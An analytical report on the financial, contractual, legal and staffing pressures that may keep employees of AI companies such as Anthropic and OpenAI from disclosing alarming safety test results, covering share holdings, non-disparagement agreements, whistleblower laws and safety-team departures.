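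A fall in the share price is the smallest of the three risks in all three cases, but only because the assumed fall is just 3%. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, so a 3% drop could be ordinary daily movement. If the finding was serious enough to have a 50% chance of cutting the price by 40%, the early hire who has sold nothing would lose an expected $7.8 million from the fall in price, more than from the other two risks combined. The most serious findings are therefore the most expensive for people with large holdings to reveal.

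A lower share price also affects everyone else who owns shares. A 3% fall would cost Anthropic's employees about $7 billion in total, or $1.3 million each on average. An anonymous source may escape dismissal but would still share in that loss, as would the source's friends at work. Colleagues therefore have a financial reason to discourage a leak, even if they would never be suspected of it.

### Pay, rewards and fraud

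Research on financial fraud offers some evidence about how employees respond to such incentives. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstate their accounts use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. The study covered 663 firms that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). Call and colleagues compared the options these firms granted while misreporting with those they granted in other years and those granted by similar firms.

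The misreporting firms gave ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other firms. Among the misreporting firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. We would expect this pattern if options discourage staff from speaking out, because false accounts usually inflate the share price and exposure lowers it.

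The study cannot show that the options caused the silence. A fast-growing company might grant many options to attract staff and also be tempted to exaggerate its profits. The study also omits firms whose misreporting never led to a lawsuit, which may include those that bought silence most successfully. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

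Share ownership could even encourage reporting, since long-term owners benefit when somebody stops a fraud before it grows. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument but also cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman in which stock that managers were free to sell discouraged reporting. Timing may explain the difference, because staying silent benefits people who can sell their shares soon but is likely to hurt those who must still hold them when the truth comes out years later. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) found signs that those who monitor a company's accounts look harder when ordinary staff receive large share grants. AI companies' safety tests have no equivalent of the annual financial audit, so large grants are less likely to bring closer scrutiny of those tests.

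Money can also encourage people to speak. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

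The three economists studied rewards by comparing health care with other industries. In the United States, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, and the government pays for much of the country's health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. This suggests that rewards work, but health care differs in other ways too. Its employees may find fraud easier to recognise, for example, because a bill for treatment that no patient received is plainly false.

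Such rewards would do less for an AI evaluator, because they come out of fines or recovered money and a dangerous test result may lead to neither. A reward would also have to be enormous to match the value of the shares many Anthropic staff own.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used the fact that American states changed their unemployment benefits at different times. When benefits rose, making dismissal less painful, employees filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety regulator. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of option grants, because employers choose how many options to grant but do not set unemployment benefits. A state could still have changed in other ways at the same time. The study also covers only complaints to a regulator about ordinary workplace hazards, and a few hundred dollars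 a week means little to someone with millions in shares. The general finding that people report more when they can better afford to lose their jobs probably applies at AI companies too.

### Enough money to leave

An employee who has sold shares has much more money to fall back on than any state provides. In the worked example, the early hire with $30 million in cash would expect to lose more dollars than the recruit, but only 4% of their total, compared with 28% for the recruit. The early hire could live without another salary and pay a lawyer for years. Frances Haugen's savings made a similar difference at Facebook, on a smaller scale.

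Staff have good reason to sell their shares when they can. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that employees of the chipmaker Cerebras who kept their shares after its listing lost money as the price dropped over the next six months. Selling protects staff against an ordinary market fall and also reduces what they would lose by revealing a finding.

When an AI company's shares are publicly traded, some employees have another reason to want a finding published. US law bars insiders from trading on important information that the public does not have, so an evaluator who knows of an alarming secret result might be unable to sell shares legally until the company publishes it. But the same rule gives other employees a reason not to ask about results outside their own work, because they can sell with less legal risk if they do not know.

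The lock-up probably makes disclosures from Anthropic employees least likely in the coming months. An employee who stays quiet until spring can sell at a price unaffected by disclosure of the risk they found. If shares keep people silent, disclosures should become more common after the main lock-up release dates. Even an increase would be hard to interpret, since many people may leave then simply because they can afford to. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what the new wealth would mean for the company.

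Some of those who leave may speak out, but wealth also makes it easy to retire quietly, and the company then loses a critic, as Hirschman warned. Some people leave before their shares vest, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

### Pledges to give the wealth away

Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in some $53 billion in matching shares. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half from a set starting point.

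The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. A founder with the average holding of $20 billion would still have $4 billion after keeping the promise.

Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal financial reason to stay silent, but it can add a larger reason to protect the charities' money. Suppose someone with $10 million of shares pledges half, and the company matches the pledge three to one. A 3% fall in the share price would then cost the employee $150,000 instead of $300,000, but the charities would lose $600,000. Anthropic has asked job candidates about the possibility of its stock becoming worthless, but an employee who would calmly accept that loss for themselves might still be troubled by a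 malaria charity losing money.

The effect could be large for people who weigh their choices by the number of lives at stake. By TechCrunch's method, the staff pledges, the match and the company's fund were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November. A 3% fall would remove $4.3 billion, enough to save 864,000 people if charities could save a life for every $5,000. If a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is again worth about 8,000 lives, a disclosure would have to cut the risk by more than 100 in a million to outweigh the lost donations.

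The arithmetic has serious faults. Charities could not spend billions more at that low cost per life, and the share price might recover. If the danger is real, the shares may fall later, perhaps after people have been hurt, so silence would only postpone the loss to charity. But an employee who wants to stay quiet could stop at the first calculation and feel generous for saying nothing.

Once a charity has received and sold the shares, later changes in the share price don't affect that gift. Many Anthropic staff cannot give away most of their shares until spring, so bad news about the company could still reduce the value of their pledges.

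The gifts could also affect outsiders. AsiaOne describes charities preparing for the windfall and names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as well placed to help direct the money. It funds AI safety among other causes. One of its founders, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and his wife reportedly moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. If independent safety groups come to rely on gifts of Anthropic shares, some of the people best able to check an evaluator's story or help with the legal bills will also have budgets that depend on the share price.

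## Confidentiality contracts, non-disparagement agreements and whistleblower law

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. The threat became public because one researcher refused to sign the agreement. AI companies have since dropped some of their strictest terms, and legislators have begun to protect staff who report dangers. But it is still much harder for staff to legally disclose a finding about risk than to give a general warning.

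### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong that he had resigned because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful models. He did not mention the papers OpenAI had asked him to sign.

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that anyone who signed those papers promised never to criticise OpenAI publicly, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or reveal the agreement's terms or existence. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, risked losing vested shares. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017.

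The ban on mentioning the agreement made it very hard to expose, because only someone who had refused to sign could talk about it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had not signed, and that the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Journalists later valued them at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but was not yet sure what he would say.

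Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman posted that the company would not take back anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. In a memo to former staff, the company said it had never cancelled any vested shares. It also promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, except where the terms bound both sides.

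If the memo was accurate, OpenAI never had to carry out its threat. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that the company released them. Hundreds of people therefore kept the secret for up to seven years, and it came out within a week of one person's comment. They had all signed the same agreement and faced the same loss, so their decisions to stay silent were not independent.

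### Similar terms at other companies

Anthropic's standard severance agreements included non-disparagement terms. Such agreements normally offer departing staff extra pay in return for promises, which puts less pressure on them than a threat to take shares they have already earned. After people began discussing the terms publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so and that the company would not enforce the terms. OpenAI's embarrassment probably prompted the change, since the Vox story had appeared two weeks before 1 June.

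Other companies still hold former staff to such promises. Sofia Liguori said in October 2026 that, at least in principle, she could never criticise Google. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a book criticising the company, and Meta obtained an order to enforce the non-disparagement agreement she had signed. According to a Future of Life Institute summary, a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

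### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Do not enforce agreements that prevent criticism.
- Give staff an anonymous way to report concerns.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
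- Do not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks.

The first three would mostly make general warnings and internal complaints safer. Only the fourth would let staff tell the public about a risk finding, which OpenAI still prohibits.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at DeepMind, was the only current employee of OpenAI or DeepMind to sign openly, and he has kept his job. Two former OpenAI employees who signed, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, so at least one AI company was willing to employ people who had publicly demanded the right to reveal confidential information. However, neither had revealed a risk finding in the letter.

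In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bars companies from obstructing reports to it. They asked it to investigate OpenAI's past non-disclosure agreements and review the company's efforts to correct them (Shah, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*). According to Transformer, the agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent reports to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. The SEC has not announced any action.

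### What staff still cannot say

Kokotajlo was not free to say everything, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI. The 2024 reforms mainly made general warnings safer. Someone in his position can now call the company reckless and support the charge with public facts, but the confidentiality agreement still forbids revealing that a particular model failed a particular test if OpenAI has kept the result private.

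In a January 2026 statement, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. The company prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets except in "protected disclosures", meaning reports the law specifically allows. A risk finding will often contain technical details that a company can call a trade secret, so what staff may reveal depends heavily on whistleblower law.

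### Whistleblower law in December 2026

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedies for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected breaches of law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Damages; fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the gravest safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Damages, court orders and legal costs |
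| EU whistleblower directive, extended by the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company or an authority; in some cases the public | Compensation and temporary court orders |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay and other losses |
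| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Employees who report to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, not law) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Breaches of federal law; serious dangers; security weaknesses | The company, regulators, the attorney general or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

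#### California

SB 53's main advance is letting some employees report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

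SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that phrase could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A court may have to decide which. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AI companies often hire contractors to test models, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to see a bad result first.

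In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised such late changes. The word "illusion" goes too far, because any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself. A company breaches the law by making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, ignoring its own published safety framework, or failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. An employee can therefore tell the attorney general that the company's public safety claims are false.

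SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal while the case continues must also consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up.

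A case at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53's easier test might not have helped her either, because harm to children one at a time would probably not meet the law's threshold of 50 casualties in a single incident.

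New York's general whistleblower law does not have this limit. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of significant danger even if only one person is at risk.

#### Europe

The AI Act extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive also protects a whistleblower's relatives if they could face retaliation at work because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 has no such protection, although both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area.

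The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, so a company that ignored an alarming test result could be breaking the law, even though the result itself is not a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

The directive also protects European staff who go public if they have reported a breach to an authority that failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. None of the American laws in the table protects a disclosure to a newspaper.

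Each EU country applies the directive through its own employment law, so it protects a researcher in Paris far more reliably than one in San Francisco. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. On this point, DeepMind's London staff have better protection than most of their colleagues in California.

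#### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

Anyone can tell the SEC that a company has deceived its investors, even if the company is private. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold.

Anthropic's staff gained further whistleblower protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers listed companies. Staff at Google and Meta already had this protection. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after executives at the energy company Enron hid huge losses.

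Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers contractors' staff.

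For an AI evaluator, the main limit is that the whistleblower's report must be about fraud. A hidden test result would count only if the company had misled shareholders about something important to them. That is more likely once the company is publicly listed, because it must then publish regular reports about its business and risks, which a hidden finding could contradict.

#### The federal bill

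Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a much lower threshold than SB 53's. Staff could not sign away these rights in a contract.

The bill has not become law. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as in committee. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent the Senate a list of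 minimum safeguards for AI. They mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but point to several gaps. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by citing almost any response. It does not clearly cover outside organisations that test models but are not paid contractors, and it does not stop an employer from threatening a whistleblower's visa.

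The bill also does not mention shares. Suppose an evaluator earning $400,000 a year is dismissed, loses $2 million in unvested shares, and wins in court two years later. The evaluator would have lost $2.8 million in salary and shares. Double back pay would come to $1.6 million plus interest, which would cover little more than half the loss unless the court also compensated for the shares.

### An alarming test result that breaks no rule

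Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case of a model that can carry out cyberattacks is a useful test of these laws. If a user talked the model past its safeguards, the attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. In their version, the company misrepresents the evaluation results. Suppose instead that it says nothing false, adds safeguards that its evaluators think anyone could get around, and prepares to release the model. One evaluator wants to warn the government.

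In California, the general law would protect the evaluator only if they could reasonably believe that the company was breaking a law. SB 53 probably would not help, because the expected damage is far below $1 billion and the Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as excluding attacks that a person directs the model to carry out. In New York, the danger alone could be enough for protection. An evaluator in Paris could argue that the company was neglecting its duty to reduce serious risks under the AI Act, and one in London could rely on the danger to people's safety. American securities law would be relevant only if the company had misled investors.

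The federal bill would probably cover the danger, but the company could argue that it had responded appropriately by adding safeguards. The evaluator would then have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, which might require evidence that only the company has.

Small changes to the case would alter the answer. If the model could launch attacks without a user's direction and cause $2 billion of damage, SB 53 would protect the evaluator, provided testing such models was part of the job. If the company ignored its own published safety framework, any of its employees in California could report that. Staff need only a reasonable belief, not proof. But an evaluator would still have to estimate whether an unprecedented attack might cause $900 million of damage or $1.1 billion, and many would want legal advice before telling anyone.

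A protected report may also achieve nothing. The institute notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. If officials do nothing and the evaluator goes to a newspaper, the American laws offer no clear protection, so anonymity matters a great deal. OpenAI has made anonymity harder to keep. According to AIWI, insiders revealed in February 2026 that the company's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to identify who had seen the information.

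### The companies' own reporting policies

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its 2024 reporting policy with a longer one, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In it, OpenAI invites reports of broken laws, broken company rules, and serious dangers to the health or safety of customers or the public. The evaluator with the cyberattack result could therefore report under this policy without identifying a broken law. Staff can report anonymously through a hotline, and the company says they may also go to government agencies, including the SEC and the California attorney general's office.

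AIWI found weaknesses in the new policy. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and the company might be able to keep an investigation secret by claiming attorney-client privilege. It is also unclear how independent the people who handle complaints are from OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

Anthropic was slower to publish its rules. In a late 2025 survey answer, included in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), it said its policy was not public but it expected to share more soon. By January 2026 it had released some details and promised to publish the full text.

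In early 2026, OpenAI's staff could study their company's complaints procedure in more detail, but Anthropic's staff had a clearer promise that their contracts would not be used against them for reporting a danger. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 in the Future of Life Institute's index for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google scored seven, and Meta and xAI scored zero. AIWI noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their policies.

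SB 53 now requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the complaints to their directors every quarter. Companies can probably still work out who complained, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

Internal reporting also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cites SEC figures suggesting that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of whistleblowers in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The figures cover different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. People who report internally are still likely to face more retaliation, because a company cannot punish someone for a report it does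 not know about.

A good policy also cannot make executives act on warnings. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

### The case for confidentiality, and the reply

AI companies have good reasons to keep some technical details from rivals and attackers, and OpenAI also cites US national security to justify its ban on revealing trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold favour whistleblower protection but accept that an overly broad law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a rival without being punished.

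The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that include whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic publicly endorsed one such bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Concern about trade secrets does not explain why a company would hide its whistleblowing policy, since a complaints procedure contains no source code. Yet when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish these policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

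The argument is also much weaker against confidential reports to officials than against leaks to the press. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. The evaluator in the example suspects no breach, so this protection does not apply. Congress could extend the protection to reports of serious dangers without allowing anyone to publish source code or give it to a competitor. Officials might still lose or leak the information, but agencies that regulate banks and medicines already handle valuable commercial secrets.

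Public disclosure is harder to defend, because nobody can take it back if the employee turns out to be wrong. Gitau and colleagues would protect it only when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Companies could reasonably object that a frightened employee might be too quick to see imminent danger. Legislators could address much of that objection by protecting employees who describe the danger, but not those who disclose the technical details needed to cause it.

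## Who is hired, who leaves and who is told

Whistleblower law helps only when somebody who knows about a finding wants to report it. A company can end up with fewer such people even if no employee changes their mind, because staff join and leave and managers decide who sees what.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the people in an organisation largely determine how it behaves, and that they grow more alike over time. Organisations attract applicants who share their values, select the ones who seem to fit, and lose employees who find that they don't. He thought this could be dangerous, because an organisation full of similar people becomes inward-looking and resists change.

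People who think nobody should build AI may never apply to an AI company. Interviewers may turn down candidates who seem likely to cause trouble, and employees who lose faith in the managers may resign. Those who remain will be more comfortable with the company's approach, even though nobody has persuaded them.

Some evidence supports the general idea. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed from one organisation to another. But a single comparison can't show whether employers hired similar people or misfits left.

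The evidence for attrition is stronger than that for attraction or selection. Billsberry (2004), in *Selecting for fit*, cites many studies of attrition but very few of selection, which he tested on 412 applicants to nine British utility companies. Applicants' chances were unaffected by whether they shared the values that senior managers ascribed to the company. Applicants who resembled the people in the recruiting department had slightly better chances, but only if they met the recruiters in person. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an experiment on attraction in which people were offered jobs at two organisations. Those who chose one were much like those who chose the other. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, add that other forces, such as equal opportunities law, push workforces towards variety.

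None of this research measured willingness to reveal a secret. But if AI companies follow the same pattern, resignations should change the workforce more than interviews do.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 are safety-motivated. Each year, 20% of the safety-motivated staff and 10% of the others leave. The company doubles its technical staff every year, and 10% of its recruits are safety-motivated. These figures are invented, except the growth rate, which is close to an estimate for OpenAI.

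After one year, 240 of the original 300 safety-motivated staff remain. The company has hired 1,130 people, including 113 who are safety-motivated, which brings the group to 353 of 2,000 staff, or 18%. After two years, the group is 506 of 4,000, or 13%.

To separate the two causes, we can rerun the example with one at a time. In the "departures only" row below, the company replaces people who leave but does not grow, and 30% of its recruits are safety-motivated. In the "growth only" row, everyone leaves at the same 10% rate. The last column gives the chance that at least one of six people picked at random is safety-motivated.

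| | Safety-motivated | All technical staff | Share | Chance of at least one in six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 88% |
| After two years, departures only | 262 | 1,000 | 26% | 84% |
| After two years, growth only | 562 | 4,000 | 14% | 60% |
| After two years, both | 506 | 4,000 | 13% | 56% |

Fast hiring causes most of the fall in the share of safety-motivated staff, even though they leave twice as often as their colleagues. Their number still rises, so a finding that everyone at the company could see would have more potential whistleblowers than before. The falling share matters when only a few people can see the finding.

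Safety teams run many of the tests, so real evaluators are not six employees picked at random. A few resignations from the safety team could therefore greatly change who sees a result, while hiring thousands of engineers elsewhere in the company may hardly change it.

### How fast the companies are diluting

At the growth and loss rates implied by figures from the data firm Zeki, people who were at OpenAI at the start of a year would make up about 40% of its technical staff by the end, and the equivalent share at Anthropic would be about 37%. After two years, the shares would be roughly 16% and 14%. Anthropic keeps far more of its staff than OpenAI does, but it hires so fast that its existing staff become a minority just as quickly.

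Anthropic's newer employees are probably less worried about AI than its early ones. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 staff, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, counted more than 500 open jobs there in August, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. New sales staff will lower the share of employees who joined out of fear of AI, but few of them are likely to see a safety test.

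Some of the most worried people may no longer apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic still uses its mission to recruit. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, Fore (2026) reported in December that Dario Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so.

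### An interview question about worthless shares

Every candidate at Anthropic has a "culture interview" with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task. In *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Axios, 2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue, and a former employee said interviewers work from suggestions rather than a script. Two former employees said the question was new, though posts on Blind, an anonymous website for workers, suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025.

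On a favourable reading, the question helps Anthropic find people who put safety above money. Someone who would calmly accept losing their shares has less reason to keep quiet about an alarming result to protect the share price. Asking people to imagine the company's collapse also suggests that Anthropic wants more than obedient staff.

But in the imagined case, Anthropic decides that safety requires the sacrifice, and the employee only has to accept the decision. A candidate could answer perfectly and still trust the company too much to ever report a finding it had chosen to withhold. To find out whether a candidate would disagree, an interviewer would have to ask what they would do if they thought a model was dangerous and the company wanted to release it anyway. Candidates do have to describe a moral quandary they have faced, and could talk about defying an employer, but how interviewers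 judge such an answer is not public.

Other evidence gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic selects for loyalty. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* as saying that Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company. According to Fortune, Amodei has said that he spends a third or more of his time looking after its culture. This evidence suggests persuasion as much as selection, and an outsider who found that Anthropic's staff thought alike could not easily tell which was the cause.

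The interview may also be a weak filter for any trait. One applicant wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. Anyone who reads that post knows what to say instead, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. If interviewers mainly favour people like themselves, as Billsberry's results suggest, the standard will drift as newer employees take over the interviews.

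### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to that and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

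Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Leike explained his resignation by writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research. Sutskever's reasons are less clear. He had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, said publicly that he regretted it, and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after that dispute, while another said it had existed from the start. Leike's resignation fits Schneider's account of misfits who leave, but Sutskever may have left more because he lost a struggle for power.

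More departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still there by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest, but could not speak for everyone's reasons. His count is only a rough guide, because he was a critic and had already left. If it is right, the group lost nearly half its members within months, a much higher rate than for OpenAI's technical staff as a whole.

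OpenAI said it would integrate the long-term safety team's work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). It did not replace the team with a similar one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more emphasis on testing models already in development. In late May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman (Fortune (2024)).

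That reorganisation could have improved safety research by bringing it closer to the models. It also separated people who had worked together on the same concern. An evaluator who found an alarming result might now work among colleagues whose main job was to finish the product, with nobody nearby who would see the result the same way. Some members stayed and continued similar work on other teams, so the company kept part of their expertise.

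### The departures of February 2026

Several more people left AI companies within a few days in February 2026, and they gave very different reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes a two-page letter by Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and of plans to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and argued in *The New York Times* that it would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells, though Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

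In the same week, Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep the company true to its aim of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist.

Only Sharma's departure clearly resembles that of a safety researcher giving up on a company's priorities, and Sharma's letter was about more than AI. Hitzig was worried about users' privacy and the influence of advertising money. The reports named no successor to either of them. If Anthropic replaced Sharma with someone equally troubled, the departure did not change the company's ability to keep a secret.

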